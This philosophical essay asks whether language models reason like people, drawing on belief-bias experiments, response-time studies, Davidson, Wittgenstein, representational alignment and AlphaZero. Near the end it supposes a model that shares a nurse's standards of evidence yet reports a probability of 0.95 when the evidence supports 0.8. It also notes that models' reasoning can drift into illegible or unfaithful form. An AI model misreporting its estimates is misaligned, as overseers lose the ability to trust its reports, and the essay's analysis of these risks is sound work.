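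Persuasive success is much weaker evidence about what the system itself holds. A debater argues whichever side she is assigned, so winning doesn't show that she believes the motion. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it lowered it, and it can't have been convinced by both sets of arguments. Nikeghbal and colleagues found the same separation between persuading others and holding a view when models argued with each other. GPT-5.1 wrote nearly a quarter of the wrong arguments that changed the most answers, more than any other model. It was also one of the hardest models to persuade when another model wrote the argument, giving up its correct answer only 15.5 per cent of the time.

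## Whether similar answers and similar mistakes show similar reasoning

A model that changes its answer after good objections but not after bad ones may still reason quite differently from the people who argue with it. Whether it reasons as we do depends partly on how similar we require it to be. We could require it to give the same answers as people, to find the same problems hard and make the same mistakes on them, or to reach its answers through the same steps.

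The two people who worked out 18 times 25 in different ways both got 450, so nobody could tell from their answers which method each had used. Teachers can often work out a pupil's method from a wrong answer, though. In column multiplication, 18 times 5 is 90 and 18 times 2 is 36, and someone who forgets to move the 36 one place to the left gets 90 + 36 = 126. Someone who halves the 18 but forgets to double the 25 gets 225. But a pupil who copied 126 from her neighbour has made the same mistake without using the same method. Language models have had a great deal of human work to copy from, so they could also repeat human mistakes without using human methods.

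Interpretationists look only at conduct, so for them a system reasons as we do if its answers and mistakes fit the same pattern of beliefs and reasons as ours. On Brandom's view, the system must be subject to the same standards as we are. It must treat a mistake as a mistake when someone points it out, but it needn't tend to make the same mistakes we do. Someone who agrees with Block will want to compare the steps that produce the answers, though Block thought that Martians could be intelligent even if their steps were nothing like ours. The mimicry objection applies most directly to shared mistakes, because human writing is full of them.

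### Answers nobody had written down

We can infer little about how a machine reasons from the fact that its answers match ours, though new mathematical results like those Schwitzgebel lists at least rule out copying a finished solution. Solving a problem that people had solved but no earlier AI system had is weaker evidence, because the newer system may have trained on a published solution that older ones never saw. Even a problem that everyone believes is open may have been solved in an old paper that uses different terms, so somebody has to search the literature before calling a proof new.

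A new proof can still contain a lot that the system recalled, such as a minor result from one paper and a technique from another. Mathematicians combine existing work in this way too. But the training data can't have supplied the combination, in which each step has to follow from earlier ones. The number of attempts also matters. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average and a program checks them all, 10,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing a proof, and much of the credit belongs to the checking. But random strings of symbols would practically never prove anything interesting, so a system that succeeds even this rarely must get many individual steps right.

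A system can do all this without reasoning as we do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. The theorem was new, but the computer's work was quite unlike a mathematician's search for a proof.

### A valid argument about whales

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion:

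- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk" is valid, because if all mammals walked, whales would have to walk too. Its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. The same reasoning would show that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and so do mice.

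People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether language models have the same bias. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and to models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

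People and models both judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief agreed. Even among problems of the same type, those that people got wrong more often tended to be harder for the models, and the models were less confident about problems that people took longer to answer.

On the Wason card task, however, the mistakes differed. Asked to test whether every D has a 3 on the back, people tend to pick the D and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. The models picked the correct pair, D and 8, more often than people did. When they went wrong, they were more likely than people to pick one of the numbers and the A, which has no bearing on the rule. This suggests a different method, just as 225 suggests a different method from 126. But when Lampinen and colleagues scored the answers another way, some of the models' errors looked more human.

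### What became of the bias

Human-like mistakes may have been a stage in the development of language models. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) describes tests on 150 problems, many with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its full size in 60 days, and the task is to say when it was half that size. The correct answer is 59 days, since the colony doubles on the last day, and the tempting answer is 30. Early, small models mostly gave answers that were neither, such as "a lot". Larger models gave the tempting answers, which disappeared in ChatGPT. A shared mistake may therefore show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, without showing that it works the way we do.

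Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. The table gives the accuracy of six of these models when logic and belief agreed and when they conflicted. The last row, calculated from the number of problems of each kind, shows how an imaginary system would have scored by calling every argument invalid.

| System | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap in points |
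|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86% | 58% | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 35% | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 75% | −14 |
| Always answers "invalid" | 78% | 26% | 52 |

A system without any beliefs can thus have the largest gap of all. The test included many arguments with made-up words, and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems on which logic and belief supposedly agreed were invalid, but only 20 of the other 78 were. The Qwen model's gap arose because it called most arguments invalid. It was no more likely to accept a valid argument when the conclusion was believable. According to the published figures, it accepted about 39 per cent of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 44 per cent of the other valid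 ones.

The results for the best models are easier to interpret, because these models got nearly everything right. They had to say only whether each conclusion followed. A perfect logician's answers would have matched the believability of the conclusions on 82 of the 160 problems, or 51 per cent, and the models' answers matched it about 52 per cent of the time. Poddar and colleagues conclude from this that the models are good at logic but struggle to judge what is plausible. The second claim doesn't follow, because correct answers would produce nearly the same figure.

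Some models still show belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reason step by step about a syllogism but still justify whichever verdict fits what they have learned about the world. *DERELAB* (2026) reports a related bias, a tendency to keep earlier beliefs despite conflicting new information, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed it in one model, Qwen3-32B.

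### Predicting what people choose

Some researchers have tried to match human behaviour choice by choice. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. The additional training also brought its internal states closer to human brain activity.

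Centaur reproduces human mistakes because its training rewarded predicting them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) therefore describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The paper objects that Centaur offers no mechanism and that the same method could fit any behavioural data, including data no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if we compare only outputs, we may rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equals. It accuses Centaur's proponents of assuming functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays rather than what it is made of. But functionalists also care about the roles of inner states, so matching outputs shouldn't satisfy them either.

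The critics are right that it is possible to predict someone's choices without making them in the same way. A woman may know what her husband will order in a restaurant without weighing up the menu as he does. But good predictions can help researchers work out how people choose. In one case study, people chose between options that several experts, some more reliable than others, had rated. An explanation generated by another language model was that people switched between two rules of thumb. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers find choices that didn't fit this explanation, where people preferred an option with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. The weighted average is a hypothesis about how people chose, which researchers can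 test further.

### How long people and models take

The time people take over a problem is another clue to how they solve it. Andrea de Varda and colleagues, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), compared this time with the length of a model's chain of thought. According to the summary in Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the correlation averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 between the averages for the seven kinds, though that is only seven data points. But according to *Think Fast* (2026), when the time people need grows tenfold, the amount of text a reasoning model needs grows about fifteenfold.

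A model might write more about problems that merely look hard. In formal logic, it could learn which forms of argument are difficult and write at length about them without searching for an answer. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out with short stories whose difficulty doesn't show in their form. One begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The task is to decide whether the ending is better explained by Alec jumping up in front of everyone or by his phone ringing during a performance.

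The 120 participants tended to take longer on the stories that the eight models wrote more about. After Arthur allowed for the length of the stories, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. Some of the variation in people's times was noise that no predictor could have explained, and the best model accounted for 35 per cent of the rest. People also made more mistakes on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. They chose correctly 47.8 per cent of the time on those stories, compared with 82.5 per cent on the ones it got right.

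Arthur argues that models which had memorised the answers would have got nearly all of them right, so the shared mistakes suggest reasoning. This is plausible, but some of the stories may be faulty. If neither of a story's two explanations was really better, people would score about 50 per cent on it, and models would often miss the official answer too, even if they had nothing else in common with people.

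People and models can also agree on which problems are hard but tackle them differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compared their successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones and contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", even after adjusting for length. Some people seem to have given up early. They made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of people's failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

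In a test of relational reasoning, Wang found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when he analysed the two groups separately. When he analysed the groups together, this no longer held for models. The difference may arise because people want to finish, which gives them a reason to stop that models lack. The data also include only one attempt per puzzle by each model, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that failed it.

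Critics of de Varda and colleagues have pointed out that models write long workings even for 2 + 2, which suggests a habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang replied by comparing easier and harder sums, such as adding two numbers or three, or adding with or without carrying. The models wrote longer workings for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, and people also took longer over the harder versions. This is evidence against mere wordiness, but it doesn't show that the models use our method, because any method that deals with a sum piece by piece takes longer when there are more pieces.

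The length of a model's written working is a crude measure of how many steps it took, and the steps it describes may not be the ones that produced the answer, as the sum of 36 and 59 showed. Human reasoning may not take place in words either. Arthur cites evidence that people with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still reason logically. So a model that wrote exactly what a person would say while thinking aloud might be similar to that person only in those words.

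### Telling a copied mistake from a shared one

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have acquired belief bias by copying bad inferences from human writing, or may have developed it for much the same reason as people did. Most of what people encounter is believable, as is most of the text that models learn to predict. Favouring believable conclusions therefore usually helps people to be right and models to predict the next word.

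New problems alone can't settle which explanation is correct. A model can't have copied a verdict on an argument nobody had written, but it may have copied the habit of favouring believable conclusions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a small model only on artificial text about imaginary animals. The text would include many statements that glorps can't swim, and a correct verdict on every argument it contained. The researchers would then give the model a valid argument concluding that glorps swim. If the model accepted other valid arguments but rejected this one, it couldn't have copied the mistake, because its training text contained no such mistakes. If it accepted the argument, but a second model trained on text with some biased verdicts rejected it, that would support copying. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments of this general kind.

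Finding the bias in the first model would show that the bias can arise without copying, but not that people and models go through the same steps. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move through water, yet sharks breathe with gills and dolphins with lungs.

An experiment that Hu and Wang describe suggests that copying doesn't explain the similarity between models' effort and people's. Researchers trained models to imitate the written reasoning of other models, which had learned by being rewarded for correct answers. The imitators' reasoning had the same form, but their effort had an average correlation of 0.34 with the time people took, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Learning to solve problems seems to have produced a closer match with people than learning to imitate written reasoning.

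Other mistakes reflect the limits of the reasoner. People forget carried digits partly because their short-term memory is limited, and do so less often with pen and paper. If a model left out a digit that it had written down clearly, this explanation wouldn't apply, and copying would be more plausible. Some mistakes are unlikely to come from us. Earlier language models often miscounted the letters in ordinary words because they receive text in pieces, not letter by letter. People who can spell rarely make this mistake, so it is evidence of a process unlike ours.

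A system that reasons better than we do will make few of our mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues mention that even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract Wason tasks in one study, so a system that solved them all would be unlike almost everyone. Researchers can learn more about such a system by making the problems harder until it fails. If it fails as chains of syllogisms get longer, whatever their subject, it is probably working through the steps. If it fails on short arguments as soon as the words are unfamiliar, it has been relying on the content. Poddar and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar words by replacing the main terms with made-up ones such as "blargs". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on both versions 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

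## What compatibility between human and artificial minds would require

A system can reason well without following the same steps as people or making the same mistakes, and people may still be able to work with it. We can define the compatibility of two minds by what each can do with the other. Suppose a clinic uses a model to study its appointment records, and the model reports that patients are more likely to miss appointments that relatives book for them. The staff need at least to understand this claim. They may also want to learn a new way of grouping patients from the model, or to argue with it about whether the records support its conclusion.

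The table lists five things that two parties might be able to do, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| What they can do | What would show it | Why the next may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Translate each other's claims | Each can restate the other's claims and predict which related claims the other will accept. | An interpreter with a good glossary can translate a sentence about quarks without knowing what a quark is. |
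| Share concepts | Both apply the concepts alike to new cases and draw the same conclusions from them. | A child who knows every rule of chess may be unable to learn why a position is lost. |
| Teach each other new concepts | The learner does better on unseen cases than before, and better than after lessons on something else. | A sceptic can learn to cast horoscopes without ever taking one as a reason to postpone a wedding. |
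| Accept the same standards for a good reason | Each withdraws a claim when the other finds a fault in it, even if the claim was convenient. | Mathematicians who live very differently can check each other's proofs. |
| Share a way of life | Each knows how to join in what the other does, and seldom finds it baffling. | |

The more demanding abilities can exist without the less demanding ones. A shepherd and his dog share much of a way of life, but neither can translate the other's claims. A cook can teach an apprentice to recognise when dough is ready even if neither has a word for how it feels.

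### Davidson on minds beyond translation

Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of a difference between minds so deep that even translation fails. Some philosophers and linguists have thought that people can differ this deeply. On their view, each of us organises experience with a conceptual scheme, a system of basic categories, and someone with a different scheme might have beliefs that none of our sentences can express. If people could differ this much from one another, they could surely differ as much from a machine.

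Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that translate into one another, and asks whether there could be a language that we couldn't translate at all. A quick argument against this is that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson accepts the conclusion but thinks it needs a better argument, because this one comes close to defining a language as whatever we can translate. He also considers a chain of languages, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Our only evidence that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian would be his saying so, in a language we had translated ourselves. Davidson thinks we would start to wonder whether we had understood him.

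In his main argument, Davidson considers what could make something a language other than our being able to translate it. One suggestion is that a language organises reality or experience. But we can organise only something that has parts, as when we arrange the shirts and shoes in a closet, and a language that picked out the same parts as ours would be very like ours. The other suggestion is that a language fits reality or experience. Davidson argues that a theory's fitting all possible evidence just means that it is true. A scheme different from ours would then have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he denies that we understand truth independently of translation. Here he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required an acceptable theory of truth for a language to give the conditions under which each sentence is true. An English speaker can state those conditions for "Es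 regnet" only by translating it.

This last step is the most doubtful. We can use Tarski's requirement to check a theory of truth for a language we can translate, but it doesn't obviously follow that nobody could say anything true in a language we can't translate.

Davidson allows that translation can partly fail. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl". He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use the word differently from us. If he had a clear view, the second is more likely, and we automatically reinterpret his word. We can do this only because we understand nearly everything else he says. Davidson concludes that we can make sense of local breakdowns when most translation succeeds, but that no evidence could force us to say that others have different concepts rather than different beliefs. He therefore denies both that there are many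 conceptual schemes and that everybody shares one.

If he is right, people may fail to understand some of what a machine says, but not all of it. The clinic's model might use a label for a group of appointments that no English word describes, and the staff could learn the label by looking at which appointments it covers. Two programs that exchange strings of numbers are a harder case. An observer can begin translating if one program sends a string and the other then fetches whichever box the first has just scanned. But she has no reason to think that the programs are talking if she can't discover any connection between the strings and what they do.

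### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel objects to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that something could exist without our being able to recognise it. He counts Davidson as an idealist, someone who thinks that what exists depends in some way on minds, and takes him to be committed to the view that we could conceive of whatever exists. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out Nagel's argument against this view. People who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old can't grasp some truths that we can. There could likewise be beings as far above us as we are above them, who know some truths that we couldn't grasp however long we studied.

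Edward objects that this explains only why it is natural to believe in thoughts we can't reach. Davidson already knew he was rejecting a natural belief, and his reason for doing so was an appeal to Tarski that Nagel never discusses.

Edward also thinks that Davidson can accept much of what Nagel wants. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess watching a player resign. The winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and both players try to explain how. The child knows every word they use but can't follow the explanation, and tests show that she never will. Similarly, superior beings might state truths that we could translate into English but still not understand.

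Nagel's analogy also gives little support to the idea of a mind wholly beyond translation. Nine-year-olds talk with adults all day and fail to grasp only a small part of what adults say to them. Beings who stood in the same relation to us would be able to talk with us too. The analogy makes it plausible that an advanced system could have some thoughts we can't grasp, even if we understood most of what it said. We might also be able to check claims we couldn't understand, just as the child can ask the winner to play on and see that checkmate comes within four moves whatever the other player does.

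In *Davidson's New Cogito*, Nagel later acknowledged that Davidson's account of how thoughts get their content doesn't reduce the objective to the subjective.

### Wittgenstein's lion

We may be able to translate a speaker's words and still not understand them. Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Many readers take this as a claim about animals. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes one who thinks Wittgenstein might have changed his mind if he had watched lions, since they already communicate and people can learn what they are communicating.

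Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, considers this and two other readings before giving his own. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think that a lion's life is too unlike ours for any noise it makes to count as speech, so a talking lion in a story is really a human in a lion's shape. Schroeder finds this plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein would have made the point by supposing that a lion does talk. Hans-Johann Glock takes the remark to mean that we could never learn a language of growls and roars. But Wittgenstein thought that we couldn't call noises a language if we couldn't learn to understand them, and he wrote that we couldn't understand the lion, not that we couldn't understand its language.

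On Schroeder's own reading, the remark is about the tempting idea that we fail to understand others because we can't see what is going on inside them. Wittgenstein supposes that a lion can put everything inside it into words. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs its predecessor fathered, and we would find this behaviour no less strange if the lion announced it beforehand. Schroeder supports his reading with an earlier draft, in which the lion's behaviour puzzles us, and with the lines that follow the remark in another manuscript. There Wittgenstein describes someone who gets angry for no reason we can see and is unmoved by what excites us.

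If Schroeder is right, even the thought log that Chalmers hopes for could leave a model puzzling. Suppose the clinic's model recommends closing every Thursday, and its log lists the goal of having no appointments on Thursdays. The staff would know the model's goal but still not understand why it mattered. A further entry about saving on heating would help, because they can see the point of saving on heating. So a log can make a system intelligible only if it connects the system's goals to something that people recognise as worth wanting or avoiding.

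Wittgenstein thought that people can also be a mystery to one another, since a traveller may master the language of a strange country and still not understand its people. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, distinguishes understanding someone's words from understanding the person, which requires understanding a whole life. The title comes from a letter Wittgenstein wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa in 1949, suggesting that people expect to understand one another because they look so alike, and would expect it less if some looked like elephants and others like cats. We may make the same mistake with language models, expecting to understand them because they write as we do, although their lives, if they have lives, are nothing like ours.

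Finding a comparison can sometimes narrow such gaps. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre discussed people who each carried a piece of wood that they believed held their soul, and who anointed themselves as if for burial if they lost it. He could translate the belief but not make sense of it. Peter Winch suggested comparing them to someone who loses an engagement ring that has been in the family for generations and feels remorse that has little to do with its price. It is harder to find anything in our lives that resembles conducting thousands of conversations at once.

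Whether a model could share a way of life with us depends partly on how broadly we understand the phrase. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life and Ways of Living*, argues that Wittgenstein's "form of life" has both a singular and a plural use, and Sandis credits her with distinguishing the one human form of life from many local ones. No model shares the human form, since none is born, eats or grows old, but a model that works with a research group every day might come to share part of that group's local form of life.

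### Comparing patterns of similarity

We can test whether two parties share concepts even if they don't share a way of life. One sign is that they treat the same things as similar. When researchers can record a system's internal states, they can measure its representational alignment with another system, meaning how closely the two match in which items they represent as alike or different. To compare two neural networks, they work out how similar each pair of items is within each network, then compare the resulting patterns. They can't compare the states number by number because the numbers in one network don't correspond to those in the other. In a hypothetical case, one network represents a cat with 4,000 numbers and another with 1,000, and the tenth number in each is unrelated.

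| Pair of items | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog and car | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The correlation between A's column and B's is 0.997, so the two networks have almost the same pattern. The correlation between A's and C's is −0.56. A cruder method is to compare only each item's nearest neighbour. These are the same in A and B for all three items, but in A and C only for the car, whose nearest neighbour is the dog. A column could also contain a person's similarity ratings, or figures calculated from recordings of brain activity.

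Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, report that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. If human brains had also arrived at this model, people and machines would share a basis for their concepts that didn't depend on machines copying us. From this conjecture, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that whatever makes models more alike, such as size or competence, should also make them more like brains.

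In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores without making them more alike. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and look for the best match. Two networks of 10 layers offer 100 pairs, and two of 40 layers offer 1,600, so the deeper networks' best score will tend to be higher by chance. To correct for such effects, Gröger and colleagues measured the scores that appeared when they shuffled the items, so that one network's representation of a cat might be matched with the other's representation of a car. After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall pattern disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still represented the same items as close neighbours, but not at similar distances.

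Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the measures that survived the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in how local they are, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the overall convergence may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match across layers, and they consider the question open. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claim a very strong form of agreement, but their evidence, overlap between neighbours, shows only a weak form.

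*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks' representations converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different systems come to share a structure, but objects that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If a state becomes active for horses and also for cows on dark nights, something has to determine whether it represents horses or horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. A high similarity score can't determine this, because two networks might make the same mistake. The paper recommends looking at what the networks use their representations for.

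Whether two systems share a concept also depends on how they use it. Both may represent whales as similar to dolphins, while only one can infer that a whale would drown if it couldn't reach the surface. Model stitching comes closer to testing use. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained connection between them, and check whether the combined network still performs the task. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a rigorous test of whether two networks' representations are interchangeable, and extends the study of convergence to networks that predict what will happen after an action.

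### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Any similarity to human players therefore can't come from copying them, and it may encode knowledge that they lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to people.

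They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful and contains nothing irrelevant. They test for this by teaching the concept to someone else and seeing whether it helps with a task, so being teachable is already part of the definition.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions in which the search preferred one line of play to others, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity along which the preferred line scored higher. For each layer, they wanted the list of numbers *v* that solved this problem:

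minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is its activity after *t* moves of an inferior one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*. Making it small leaves most of them at zero, so that the concept involves as little of the network as possible. A list of only zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the calculation also needs some margin between the two sides. When the preferred line avoids something instead of achieving it, the inequality is reversed.

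Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were no use for teaching. Some represented familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A second filter kept only those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from games between strong human players. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original concepts.

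Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking on the side of the board where the kings usually shelter, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn early which ideas suit which positions and then stop considering others, a habit AlphaZero does not have.

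The grandmasters' improvement after studying AlphaZero's examples is good evidence that people can learn from a system trained without human games. It also suggests that concepts can sometimes be taught through examples, without anyone putting them into words. But four exceptional players are a small sample, and some of their improvement on their own earlier attempts may have come from practice. They may also have learned a different idea that leads to the same moves, rather than AlphaZero's concept.

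We can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies beyond human reach, because Schut and colleagues selected the concepts that were easiest to teach. The discarded 97.6 per cent doesn't measure it either, since many of those concepts were already known or too specific to be worth teaching. Schut and colleagues offer other evidence that AlphaZero knows things people don't: its activity varied in more independent ways on positions from its own games than on positions from human games. In one layer, the counts were 8,269 for its own games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. An unfamiliar mixture of positions could produce that difference without any new idea about chess.

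### Working that drifts from ordinary language

Other systems have become harder for people to follow. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model mainly by rewarding it for correct answers, without first giving it examples of readable working. In January 2025 the company reported that the model's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, the model's performance fell slightly. That year researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research published working by OpenAI's o3 model that used words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that English speakers don't.

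Davidson's approach to the ketch and the yawl should often work here. Most of the words around an odd use of "vantage" are ordinary English, so a reader can guess its meaning from context. She can then test her guess by replacing the word with a paraphrase and letting the model continue. If the model goes on as before, but goes wrong when she substitutes a phrase with a different meaning, her translation is probably correct. Doctors' notes are just as unreadable to outsiders, so unreadability alone doesn't show that a model thinks in an alien way.

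But a model's strange words may have no meaning to translate. They might help the model only by giving it more computation, as meaningless filler sometimes does. In 2024 researchers at Meta built a model that could skip words and feed its internal state directly into its next step. Davidson's argument is about speech, so it doesn't guarantee that we can translate such a state, which need not be speech. We would have to rely on interpretability research to understand it. Compatibility may therefore depend partly on whether developers choose to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary language, perhaps making it perform less well. Even then, the readable reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

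### Whether shared standards require shared aims

AlphaZero and the grandmasters had the same aim, which made it easy to agree on what counted as a good reason for a move. But people can also share standards for judging claims without wanting the same things. Two chess opponents want opposite results, yet after the game they can usually agree on where one of them went wrong, and prosecutors and defence lawyers recognise the same flaws in a witness's evidence.

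Agreeing about how strong the evidence is doesn't always mean agreeing that it is strong enough. Suppose a refrigerator at the clinic failed overnight, and the nurse and the model both put the probability that the vaccines are still good at 0.95. Using good vaccines brings a gain *G*, and using spoiled ones brings a loss *L*. It is worth using them if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

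If the model treats the loss as 9 times the gain, it needs a probability above 0.9 and recommends using the vaccines. If the nurse treats the loss as 99 times the gain, she needs more than 0.99 and throws them away. They have the same evidence, probability and decision rule, but each may think the other misjudges how much evidence is enough.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face this problem whenever they accept a hypothesis, since they have to decide how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report the probability and leave the decision to others. That would work for the nurse, who could take the model's figure of 0.95 and apply her own threshold. Jeffrey's approach is harder to apply when a model has already made many small decisions, such as which temperature readings to ignore, because each depends on a judgement about which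 mistakes matter.

Reasons to act depend more directly on aims. The fact that a treatment will add a month to someone's life is a reason to give it only if the extra month matters. Two parties who disagree about whether it matters can agree on every fact and still not accept the same reasons. Lewis went further and thought we couldn't interpret Karl at all unless his basic values were more or less like ours. This seems too strong, since chess players understand AlphaZero's moves by attributing to it only the aim of winning.

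The aim of getting the answer right does seem necessary, even when the question is purely factual. A debater who wants only to win may know exactly which arguments are bad and use them anyway. Similarly, a model might share the nurse's standards for judging evidence and still report 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.8, if its training had rewarded it for avoiding waste. She could find this out by checking its figures against what happened to earlier batches, but not by asking it whether it accepts her standards.
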